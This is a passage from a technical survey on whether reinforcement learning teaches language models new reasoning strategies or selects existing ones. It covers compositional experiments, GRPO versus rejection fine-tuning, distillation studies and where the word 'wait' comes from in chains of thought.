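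With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of held-out problems overall and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those two levels within 16 attempts. Training first made single contractions more reliable. The model then began to produce compressed steps and reused the valid ones, which overtook single contractions near iteration 12,500. Stopping the run well before that point would mainly have shown the model getting better at steps it already knew.

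The result depended on how the pretraining text arranged its contractions. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight that makes the random generator favour contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the contraction has a 1 in 4 chance at weight 1 and a 4 in 7 chance at weight 4, the default. A higher weight produces more contractions, and more of them in a row. At low weights, reinforcement learning never reliably led to compressed steps. The researchers then built a text with as many contractions as at weight 2, but more scattered, and the model trained on it behaved much like the weight 1 model. The base model evidently needed training on consecutive contractions before reinforcement learning could lead it to compress them into fewer steps.

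At the harder levels, the token limit rules out the base model's only method, which is to reduce a word one contraction at a time. With more tokens, the base model might have reduced the same words this way. Reinforcement learning produced a shorter procedure that the base model almost never writes, but the experiment doesn't show whether training also made it possible to reduce words that the base model couldn't reduce at any output length.

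Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify Boolean circuits, which are chains of logic gates such as AND and OR. They replaced the gates' names with arbitrary tokens. SFT taught the model what each token does and how to remove one gate at a time, and GRPO then rewarded correct final forms under a 128-token limit. At four of the five difficulty levels, the circuits were too long to simplify one gate at a time within that limit. Out of 40 held-out circuits at each of these four levels, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. A program checked every step of these solutions and found none invalid.

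The solutions relied on shortcuts that remove several gates at once. The SFT examples had demonstrated none of the four below.

| Shortcut | Required during reinforcement learning | Correct uses on held-out circuits |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

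$Y \oplus Y$ is always false and $Y \oplus \neg Y$ is always true, so the first three shortcuts all remove a part whose value is constant. The model applied this operation to a case where training never required it. The last shortcut works on a different principle, and the model never used it. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data presumably included ordinary Boolean algebra, and the model may have linked the disguised gates to it once SFT had taught it how they behave. This doubt does not apply to the grammar experiment.

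### Why GRPO filters out bad steps

In the grammar, GRPO ended well ahead of rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on the model's own correct answers. RFT improved quickly at first but levelled off, and the model it trained wrote many illegal shortcuts. Both methods sampled four answers per problem, so GRPO's lead did not come from more exploration.

A short calculation by Abdulsalam and colleagues explains the difference. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, and some feature, such as an illegal shortcut, appears in a share $f_c$ of the correct answers and a share $f_w$ of the wrong ones. The feature then appears in $n f_c$ correct answers, each with an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$, and in $(G-n) f_w$ wrong ones, each with $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. Together these advantages come to

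$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\,(f_c - f_w).$$

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both correct and wrong answers, so the direction of the push depends on the sign of the bracket. The bracket is the feature's share among correct answers minus its share among wrong ones.

Suppose that in a group of eight answers, two of them correct, an illegal shortcut appears in one correct answer and five wrong ones. Under GRPO, the correct answer contributes an advantage of $+1.732$ and the five wrong ones contribute a total of $-2.887$, which sum to $-1.155$. GRPO therefore makes the shortcut less likely, even though one answer that used it earned the reward. RFT discards the six wrong answers and trains on the two correct ones, so the model learns to copy the shortcut along with the rest of that answer.

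The calculation ignores clipping, the KL term and differences in length, and Abdulsalam and colleagues offer it only as an argument about direction. They also show that RFT with unlimited fresh samples would initially move the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. In the example, the shortcut appears in 75% of all answers but only 50% of the correct ones, so training on a very large set of correct answers would tend to make it rarer too. In practice, RFT falls behind because it trains repeatedly on small sets of answers and picks up their accidental flaws, which fits its fast start and later plateau.

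GRPO's filter does not check whether a strategy follows the rules, so the same formula would reinforce an illegal shortcut if it were more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. This comparison also yields Wen and colleagues' condition that sound reasoning chains must succeed more often than unsound ones.

### Learning to combine known functions

A model that knows two functions $f$ and $g$ may still fail to compute $f(g(x))$. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions this way. They wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names. One function encloses every character in « and », and another deletes repeated neighbours. For the string *aab*, deleting first gives «a»«b» and enclosing first gives «a»«a»«b», so the order matters.

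Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately through RFT. The researchers included the definitions in the prompts when collecting correct answers but removed them for training, so the model had to memorise what each named function did. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the function names. The model trained on some of the functions, and the researchers held back the rest for testing. The table gives accuracy on nested problems built from the held-back functions.

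| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on a mix of single functions and pairs did about as well on three functions and raised accuracy on four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two at a time.

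Yuan and colleagues think this explains part of the evidence for selection. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. But on problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide this growing lead on the hard ones. Yuan and colleagues consider about 1,000 attempts a practical limit for such comparisons.

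The types of error also changed. Yuan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify answers to the three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and more than a third misread it. Afterwards, none ignored it, and the most common error was a mistake within one of the functions.

Some of this ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on single string functions it solved about 20%, and with string pairs in the training mixture it solved 35%. None of these models had reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that was trained on string pairs but had not learned the basic Countdown steps failed completely.

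In the string experiment, reinforcement learning may have restored an existing skill rather than taught a new one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost certainly seen nested function calls in code, and the first stage then trained it only on single calls. It may have picked up a habit of treating every prompt as a single call, which reinforcement learning on pairs then removed. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that, in a large pretrained model, learning to compose is hard to tell apart from amplifying patterns of composition already learned in pretraining. The transfer to Countdown is consistent with either explanation.

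Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how much the model needs to see before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned single problems in finite-field arithmetic through SFT, then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. Accuracy improved greatly if SFT had included some two-part chains, and did not improve at all if it had included none. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their starting model could already solve in some attempts, whereas a model that never completes a three-part chain gets no reward to learn from. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) returns to the string task and finds that reinforcement learning substantially improves accuracy across nesting depths after SFT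 on composed examples.

How well models learn to combine skills depends on the shape of the combination as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose solutions had new tree shapes. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on trees that branch mostly to the right, even compared with other trees of the same depth.

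### Are better single steps enough?

Wang and colleagues' account requires only that models carry out individual steps more reliably, not that they learn a new way of combining them. To test this, they invented four algebraic systems and trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, for 100 training steps of GRPO. In one system, a state is three letters, and combining two states adds them letter by letter, wrapping round after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The test problems chained two to five operations.

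After training, models solved 22.6% of the problems that a base model had failed 128 times out of 128, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%. The base model could probably already have solved some of them occasionally, since 128 failures do not rule out a success rate of 1%, but a rise to 60% is far too large to be due to chance. After training, success on whole problems closely tracked the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some operations they had previously mastered, though Qwen mostly avoided this.

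The string experiment did not follow the multiplication rule. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%. If combining functions added no errors, the model would have solved $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of pairs and $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of triples, but it solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no triples. The model's difficulty was in combining the functions. Wang and colleagues' models, by contrast, could probably already work through an expression one operation at a time, so they were limited only by how reliably they performed each operation.

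The two results support the building view to different degrees. The finding that reliable steps make long problems feasible also fits easily with the selection view, because the method has not changed. Learning to nest functions, or to collapse several contractions into one, does change the method and is harder to describe as choosing among the base model's answers.

Two other studies found that training models on separate skills does not reliably teach them to combine those skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), which uses mathematics problems, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each of two skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on the individual skills alone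 may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

The same reinforcement learning can produce different results depending on what the model learned beforehand. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of invented people, taught a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model some of the facts through training, and supplied others only in the prompt. A typical question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember the rest. One version of the model learned to recall facts and to read them from the prompt as separate skills. Another trained directly on questions that combined the two.

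Direct SFT on combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar chains of relations but only 18% on chains with a relation that no training question had used. The model trained on the skills separately scored 35% and 24%. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the separately trained model, which was still clearly ahead of the version without reinforcement learning at 512 attempts per question. The same data barely changed the directly trained model, and the version without reinforcement learning had caught up by 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore expanded what the separately trained model could solve but only sharpened abilities the directly trained model already had.

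A low starting score does not explain the larger gain. Cheng and colleagues gave some models just enough combined SFT to match the starting accuracy of the model with separate skills, and these models gained very little from reinforcement learning. Models that had learned only one of the two skills also failed to generalise well. Reinforcement learning also changed where the model with separate skills first went wrong. Beforehand, 86% of its first mistakes came from facts in the prompt, usually early in the chain. Afterwards, 70% came from facts it had to remember, usually near the end.

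### Carrying the result over to natural mathematics

The experiments with grammars, strings, biographies and invented algebras all used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. They also depended on researchers knowing which steps the model had learned and being able to keep combinations of those steps out of its earlier training. In mathematics, a tester can rarely tell which combinations are new to a base model, because the web pages and textbooks it was trained on contain many complete solutions. Yuan and colleagues leave natural domains such as mathematics and programming to future work.

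*Composition-RL* (2026) is somewhat closer to ordinary training. It joins two existing problems with checkable answers, so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4B model reached 69% accuracy after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show what the starting models could have solved in hundreds of attempts. Chaining two finished problems is also simpler than finding the intermediate steps of a proof, which the question doesn't identify.

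The longest-running test on natural problems is Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Its developers argue that reinforcement learning can expand a model's reasoning well beyond that of the base model in domains that earlier training covered poorly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained one such model, starting from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and using about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs.

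Nvidia chose several settings to keep the model's answers varied. It sampled at a temperature of 1.2 and set the upper clipping limit at 40% instead of the usual 20%, so that the probability of unlikely tokens could rise faster. It also kept a weak KL penalty against a reference copy of the model, and replaced that copy with a recent version whenever progress stalled or training became unstable. Without such a reset, performance on one programming benchmark dropped sharply.

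Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of tags even on simple arithmetic. On several harder groups of puzzles, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. Nvidia attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge and suggests adding more fine-tuning data. That explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a model must learn the component skills first. The report gives no results for large numbers of attempts per problem.

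Wu and colleagues, four of whom also contributed to the Nvidia report, ran that test. ProRL's first version kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts they tried, but the starting model caught up on nine others. In hard graph colouring, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles on a single attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. In a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt to the starting model's 4%, but at 1,024 attempts it scored 30% to the starting model's 40%.

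Results in mathematics gave less support to the view that reinforcement learning builds new strategies. ProRL's second version solved nine mathematics questions that the starting model had missed in thousands of attempts, but failed on 62 that the starting model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains partly because the starting model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 questions, leaving only 136 to gain. The trained model gained 6.6% of the unsolved questions and lost 4.4% of the solved ones. On puzzles and other subjects outside mathematics, where there was more room to improve, it gained 5.5% of the unsolved questions and lost 9.8% of the solved ones.

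A weaker starting model leaves more questions unsolved. Wu and colleagues compared OLMo-2-1B before and after reinforcement learning, with 256 attempts per mathematics question. The trained model solved 83 questions that the starting model had not, about 12% of those left unsolved, and failed 104 that the starting model had solved, also about 12%. Some of these changes must be due to chance. Repeating the sampling for each model would show how many of the 83 gains are real. Checking the solutions to those questions step by step, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did for circuits, would show whether any of them uses a method the starting model lacked.

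## The view that long chains of thought come from the training data

A third view is that models learn to write long, self-checking chains of thought from examples, either in mid-training or through SFT on a stronger model's traces. Reinforcement learning may later make this style more or less common, but on this view rarely creates it.

The difference between the two training methods gives some reason to expect this. In SFT, a trace that contains "wait" forty times pushes the model towards the word forty times. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the word itself before a reward can reinforce it. Abdulsalam and colleagues calculate that even then, GRPO makes the word more likely only if it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

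A model could learn its style from examples and still gain new problem-solving strategies from reinforcement learning. The account therefore doesn't settle the dispute between the selection and building views, which is about what a model can solve.

### Training on long and short answers

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers to the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems. One set of answers had long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, and the other had short chains from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. They drew between 32 and 256 answers to each question and kept the correct ones, so larger training sets had more solutions to the same questions.

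Models trained on short chains of thought levelled off below 55% accuracy on MATH-500, and going from about 0.25 billion to 1.5 billion training tokens added only about 3 points. Models trained on long chains passed 70% at 3.5 billion tokens and were still improving. Reinforcement learning then added more than 3 points to the long-chain models and almost nothing to the short-chain ones.

The two sets of answers came from different teachers, so the gap might reflect what the teachers knew as well as how they wrote. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed this difference in *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) by using a single teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which can answer with its long reasoning switched on or off. They had it answer 1.6 million questions both ways, then trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5B to 14B parameters on the answers, without reinforcement learning. On mathematics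 and open-ended general questions, a 3B student trained on the reasoning answers matched or came close to a 14B student trained on the direct ones. The benefit was much less consistent on general multiple-choice questions.

Long answers also take more computation to train on and to generate. Students trained only on reasoning answers never had the best accuracy for the computation used in training. When Boizard and colleagues mixed the two kinds of answer, the students switched abruptly to writing at length once reasoning answers exceeded half of the mixture. In this experiment, the proportion of examples alone determined which style a model used.

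Training examples that merely contain reflective steps seem to work less well than chains a model wrote from start to finish. Yeo and colleagues built artificial long chains by prompting an ordinary model for one step at a time, such as breaking down the problem or solving a part of it, and having OpenAI's o1-mini write the reflections. They compared these with complete chains written by QwQ-32B-Preview, using about 200,000 examples of each. Training on the artificial chains gave 48.2% accuracy on MATH-500, and training on the QwQ chains gave 54.1%. After reinforcement learning, the figures rose to 52.4% and 59.4%.

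Yeo and colleagues also compared zero RL with SFT from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model scored 52.0% on MATH-500. Zero RL raised this to 77.4%, SFT on long chains to 84.0%, and SFT followed by RL to 85.9%. The comparison is only approximate, because the reward in the last run also depended on answer length and the zero RL run had a much shorter output limit.

### How few examples are enough

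Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a reasoning model on only 1,000 examples. They collected 59,000 questions and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. They then removed every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve and chose 1,000 of the rest from 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. SFT of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0% (from 8 to 15 of the 30 questions), although a grading model had marked only 53.6% of the traces correct.

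Models trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, by trace length alone, or by diversity alone scored on average about 30 points lower on AIME 2024 than the model trained on the curated 1,000. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial improvement over the curated set.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, report 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after SFT on 817 examples. They explain the result with their Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, which holds that if a model already has the mathematical knowledge from pretraining, a few well-made examples are enough to show it how to use that knowledge at length. On this hypothesis, the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is, not on how hard the problems are. Ye and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as a computationally intensive search for the same kind of reasoning that a person can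 select directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise takes the *s1* result to show that the ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

The small numbers of examples don't reflect much of the work involved. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions, using DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models to find ones that those models often got wrong. The *s1* examples came from a strong reasoning model, and Qwen had already fine-tuned the student model. The results show that a well-prepared model can learn a long reasoning style from few examples.

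*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that the ability was already there. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces and compared each with its starting model on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Fine-tuned models did about as well with one attempt as their starting models did with roughly 2 to 16, which is the pattern the selection view predicts for reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of the problems with eight attempts, and fine-tuning improved it only slightly.

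Larger datasets still help, at least for smaller models. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes a public project that trained four generations of 7B models on reasoning traces. As the training set grew from 17,000 examples to 114,000, one million and then 1.2 million, scores on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 29.3%, 60.7% and then 69.0%. The selection of questions and the teacher model also changed between generations, so size accounts for only part of the gain. At 32B, DeepSeek's distilled model, trained on 800,000 samples, also did far better on this test than Muennighoff and colleagues' model, trained on 1,000.

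Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to design the last dataset. In each one, they changed a single step of the data preparation, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 31,600 examples, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests in mathematics, code and science.

The student scored higher on average when trained on QwQ-32B's traces than on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9 points when the questions were about code and 2.6 when they were about mathematics. But R1 was the stronger model, scoring 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on a set of graduate-level science questions and 23 points higher on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems. QwQ-32B and the student both come from the Qwen2.5 family, so QwQ-32B's traces may have been easier for this student to learn. Experiments with a student from another family would test this.

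Guha and colleagues found that several answers to the same question were about as useful as single answers to more questions. They therefore took 16 answers per question to enlarge the dataset without finding new questions. They also got better results by drawing the questions from one or two good sources than by mixing 16.

Checking the answers did not help. For mathematics, the researchers generated twice as many answers as they needed and compared ways of discarding half. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6%, and training on answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0%. The final dataset contains all the answers, right and wrong. A 7B model trained on it scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which started from a different Qwen model.

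### What a student learns from a trace

If wrong answers do little harm, the student must be learning something other than the solutions. To find out what, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct QwQ-32B-Preview solutions to mathematics problems, damaged them in different ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training examples | Average accuracy |
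|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces, unchanged | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| Two-thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5% |
| Two-thirds of the steps replaced with steps from other traces | 52.0% |

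Damage to the content lowered scores by at most about 4 points, except when every digit was replaced, while damage to the order and connection of the steps eliminated the gain or left the model worse than before. Small differences in the table mean little, because two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 questions. For instance, removing a fifth of the sentences with reflection markers gave a lower score than removing all of them.

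Models trained on shuffled or partly deleted reasoning steps learned to use words that signal reflection, but not to connect one step to the next. Those trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of their answers with a word such as "alternatively" or "wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Those trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used reflection markers 45 times as often as the starting model, although their accuracy was lower.

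The study's title somewhat overstates the result by saying that structure matters and content does not. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already had much of the knowledge needed for all the problems in the damaged traces, so it may have gained little from their content. Wrong digits would do more harm to a student model that lacked the relevant mathematics.

### When distillation teaches new knowledge

Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model beat its base model however many attempts the two were given, while the models trained with reinforcement learning did not consistently beat theirs. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) asked whether the distilled model's gain came from the teacher's way of reasoning or from mathematics the student hadn't known.

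Kim and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and sampled 256 answers to each MATH training question. They dropped every question that the model never solved, then had QwQ-32B answer the others and used up to four correct answers per question for SFT. The training data therefore contained better reasoning, but only about problems the model could already solve. They compared the resulting model with DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which started from the same base and was trained on 800,000 samples covering a much wider range of questions.

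The restricted student improved from 60% to 68% on MATH-500, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead of the base model throughout. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's student solved 21 of the 30 questions (70.0%) within 256 attempts. The base model solved 17 (56.7%), and solved no more with 512 attempts.

The same difference appears on the hardest questions in MATH-500. The base model had solved 18 of them between one and four times each in 256 attempts. The restricted student never solved 7 of these, and DeepSeek's student never solved 2. A question with a true success rate of 2 in 256 has about a 13% chance of going unsolved in another 256 attempts. Chance could therefore explain two or three of the losses, but probably not seven.

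Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation lets a model solve new kinds of problems only when it brings new knowledge, and that teaching only a new way of reasoning makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher from the other student and at least 25 times as many examples, and nobody measured which facts or methods were new to it. Training a third student on 800,000 traces for problems it could already solve would separate the effect of new knowledge from the effect of more data. The experiments also cover only models with 1.5B and 3B parameters.

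### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is a much broader test of where the style begins. The researchers counted the word "wait" in the answers of 120 models and checkpoints to MATH-500 problems. Counting a word requires no judgement about whether a model is really reflecting, so they could apply the same measure to every stage of training. They treated the word as nearly absent below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens.

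They examined 18 zero RL runs from base models that lacked the word, with 0.5B to 32B parameters. In 17 of the runs, the word stayed below the threshold, while accuracy across all 18 rose by a median of 42.9 points. Other openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not take its place. Of 14 models trained with SFT on reasoning traces, also from bases that lacked the word, 13 used it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The fourteenth, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

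| Starting point and training | MATH-500, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SFT on DeepSeek's traces (R1-Distill) | 35.8% → 89.5% | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, zero RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B after pretraining, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
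| Olmo 3 7B Base, zero RL (RL-Zero) | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The models in the first two rows were trained from the same base model and reach nearly the same accuracy, but one writes "wait" about once every 300 tokens and the other wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. The base model's starting score differs between the two rows because each test used the trained model's prompt format. Part of the accuracy gain, both here and in the median gain of 42.9 points, therefore comes from the model learning to answer in the required format.

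Olmo 3's published checkpoints show most clearly when the word became common. It was rare throughout pretraining and about 100 times as common after mid-training, when the Allen Institute added reasoning traces to the data. This timing is consistent with the traces being the cause, but mid-training also changed the text in many other ways. Training two copies of the model, one with the traces and one without, would show whether the traces were responsible. Some newer base models, including all four Qwen3.5 bases that Kou and colleagues tested, also use the word before any reinforcement learning.

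The exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner, a zero RL recipe that Kou and colleagues tested on Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000, mostly to correct itself. At the base model's rate, the word would appear in about one of every 54 groups of eight 1,000-token answers, so a long run would have had a few occurrences to reinforce. Kou and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's pretraining data included reasoning traces, but Alibaba's report doesn't make clear whether it did. The recipe must also matter, since Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run on the same base model produced a model that almost never wrote the word.

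The effect of reinforcement learning on a word the base model already uses also varies. Olmo 3's RL-Zero run more than doubled the word's rate of use, and Xiaomi's zero RL run on its MiMo-7B base raised it from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no KL term, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. Reinforcement learning raised the rate only from 3.9 to 4.5 for Olmo 3 Think, which had already been through SFT and DPO.

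Reinforcement learning can remove the word "Wait" completely. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces containing sentences that began with "Wait", after which the model used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the word did not appear in 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when the length limit was much higher. Under the original limit, training might only have been favouring short answers, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had reached that limit and earned no reward.

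Training can also bring back a style that an earlier stage taught for a different setting. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to Qwen3 models with their long reasoning switched off. For the 8B model, the average number of reflection words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13.0. The same model uses about 120 to 130 with its reasoning switched on, so it had already learned to reflect often.

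### Whether "wait" still signals an error

A word can become more common because a model finds more mistakes or because it uses the word out of habit. Kou and colleagues separated the two with what they call an alarm test. They took the correct opening steps of a solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and the researchers recorded how often "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate, $HR$, is the share of continuations with the word after an error, and the false-alarm rate, $FA$, is the share after correct steps. Two standard measures from the psychology of perception combine them:

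$$d' = z(HR) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(HR) + z(FA)].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the word separates errors from correct steps better. A lower $c$ means the model uses the word more readily in either case.

| Model | After an error | After correct steps | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
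| Olmo 3 Base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, final | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at reacting to errors, but also more likely to write "wait" when nothing was wrong. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection to errors, but it did not. Olmo 3 picked up the word in mid-training and got better at using it during reinforcement learning, which counts against a strong form of the training-data view. However, reinforcement learning barely changed how Olmo 3 Think responded.

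Even in the trained model, a single "wait" is weak evidence of a mistake. If 5% of steps contained an error, only about 13% of the model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11% for the base model. The test also covers only arithmetic errors that someone else inserted, which may be easier for the model to notice than its own mistaken approach.

In a small check that agreed with the alarm test, human experts read 60 sentences from the base model and the final RL-Zero model without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how the sentences were chosen, Kou and colleagues estimated that genuine revisions had risen from 1.3% to 15.9%. When they used one of two language models they tried as automatic judges, the estimate for the same sentences fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. Studies that rely on such a judge could therefore report a decrease in revisions when there was an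 increase.

### The "aha moment" and the origin of ability

Guo and colleagues reported that words such as "wait" became several times more common during R1-Zero's training. They described an "aha moment" in which the model stopped mid-solution to reconsider its approach. The episode became well known as a sign that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reflect without any examples.

The growth in reflective language doesn't show that reinforcement learning introduced the habit, because Olmo 3 went through a similar increase from a base model that already used the word "wait". DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers by OpenAI's models, though it is unclear how many included self-correction. The model's weights are public, so a tester could count how often it writes "wait" under R1-Zero's prompt. The largest model in Kou and colleagues' zero RL runs had 32B parameters,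 and DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is about twenty times that size, may behave differently.

Some of the behaviour may also come from ordinary web text. Yeo and colleagues searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used in pretraining, for phrases typical of an "aha moment". They found many matches in forum threads, where people propose methods and correct each other. When they applied zero RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose, but "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" did not become clearly more common. They suggest that the model may have been too small or that its earlier training may have contained too many short solutions.

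None of this shows where the ability to solve problems comes from, because style and ability can change separately. Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 91.4% on MATH-500 while hardly using the word, and Li and colleagues' student models used it constantly while getting worse. Kim and colleagues found that their reinforcement-trained 1.5B and 3B models wrote fewer reflection markers than the base models, and that their answers did not get longer.

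The style still has some practical effect once a model has learned it. Muennighoff and colleagues prevented their model from ending its reasoning and added "Wait" to its text, which often led it to check its work. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two questions, and its score on a set of 198 science questions from 56.6% to 59.6%, a gain of six. Accuracy stopped improving after about six such interventions, and too many could send the model into loops.

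Tracing a student's reasoning to its training data also does not explain how the teacher learned to reason. QwQ-32B, which supplied traces for Qwen3, Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts, was trained with reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues showed that a student can gain nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning by training on the resulting model's answers. Their 1.5B base model scored 62.6% on MATH-500, and SFT on its own correct answers raised this only to 63.4%. SFT on correct answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning raised it to 74.2%, close to that version's 74.8%. The student learned only from written examples, but those examples were better because they came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

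## Why the same zero RL recipe gives different results on different base models

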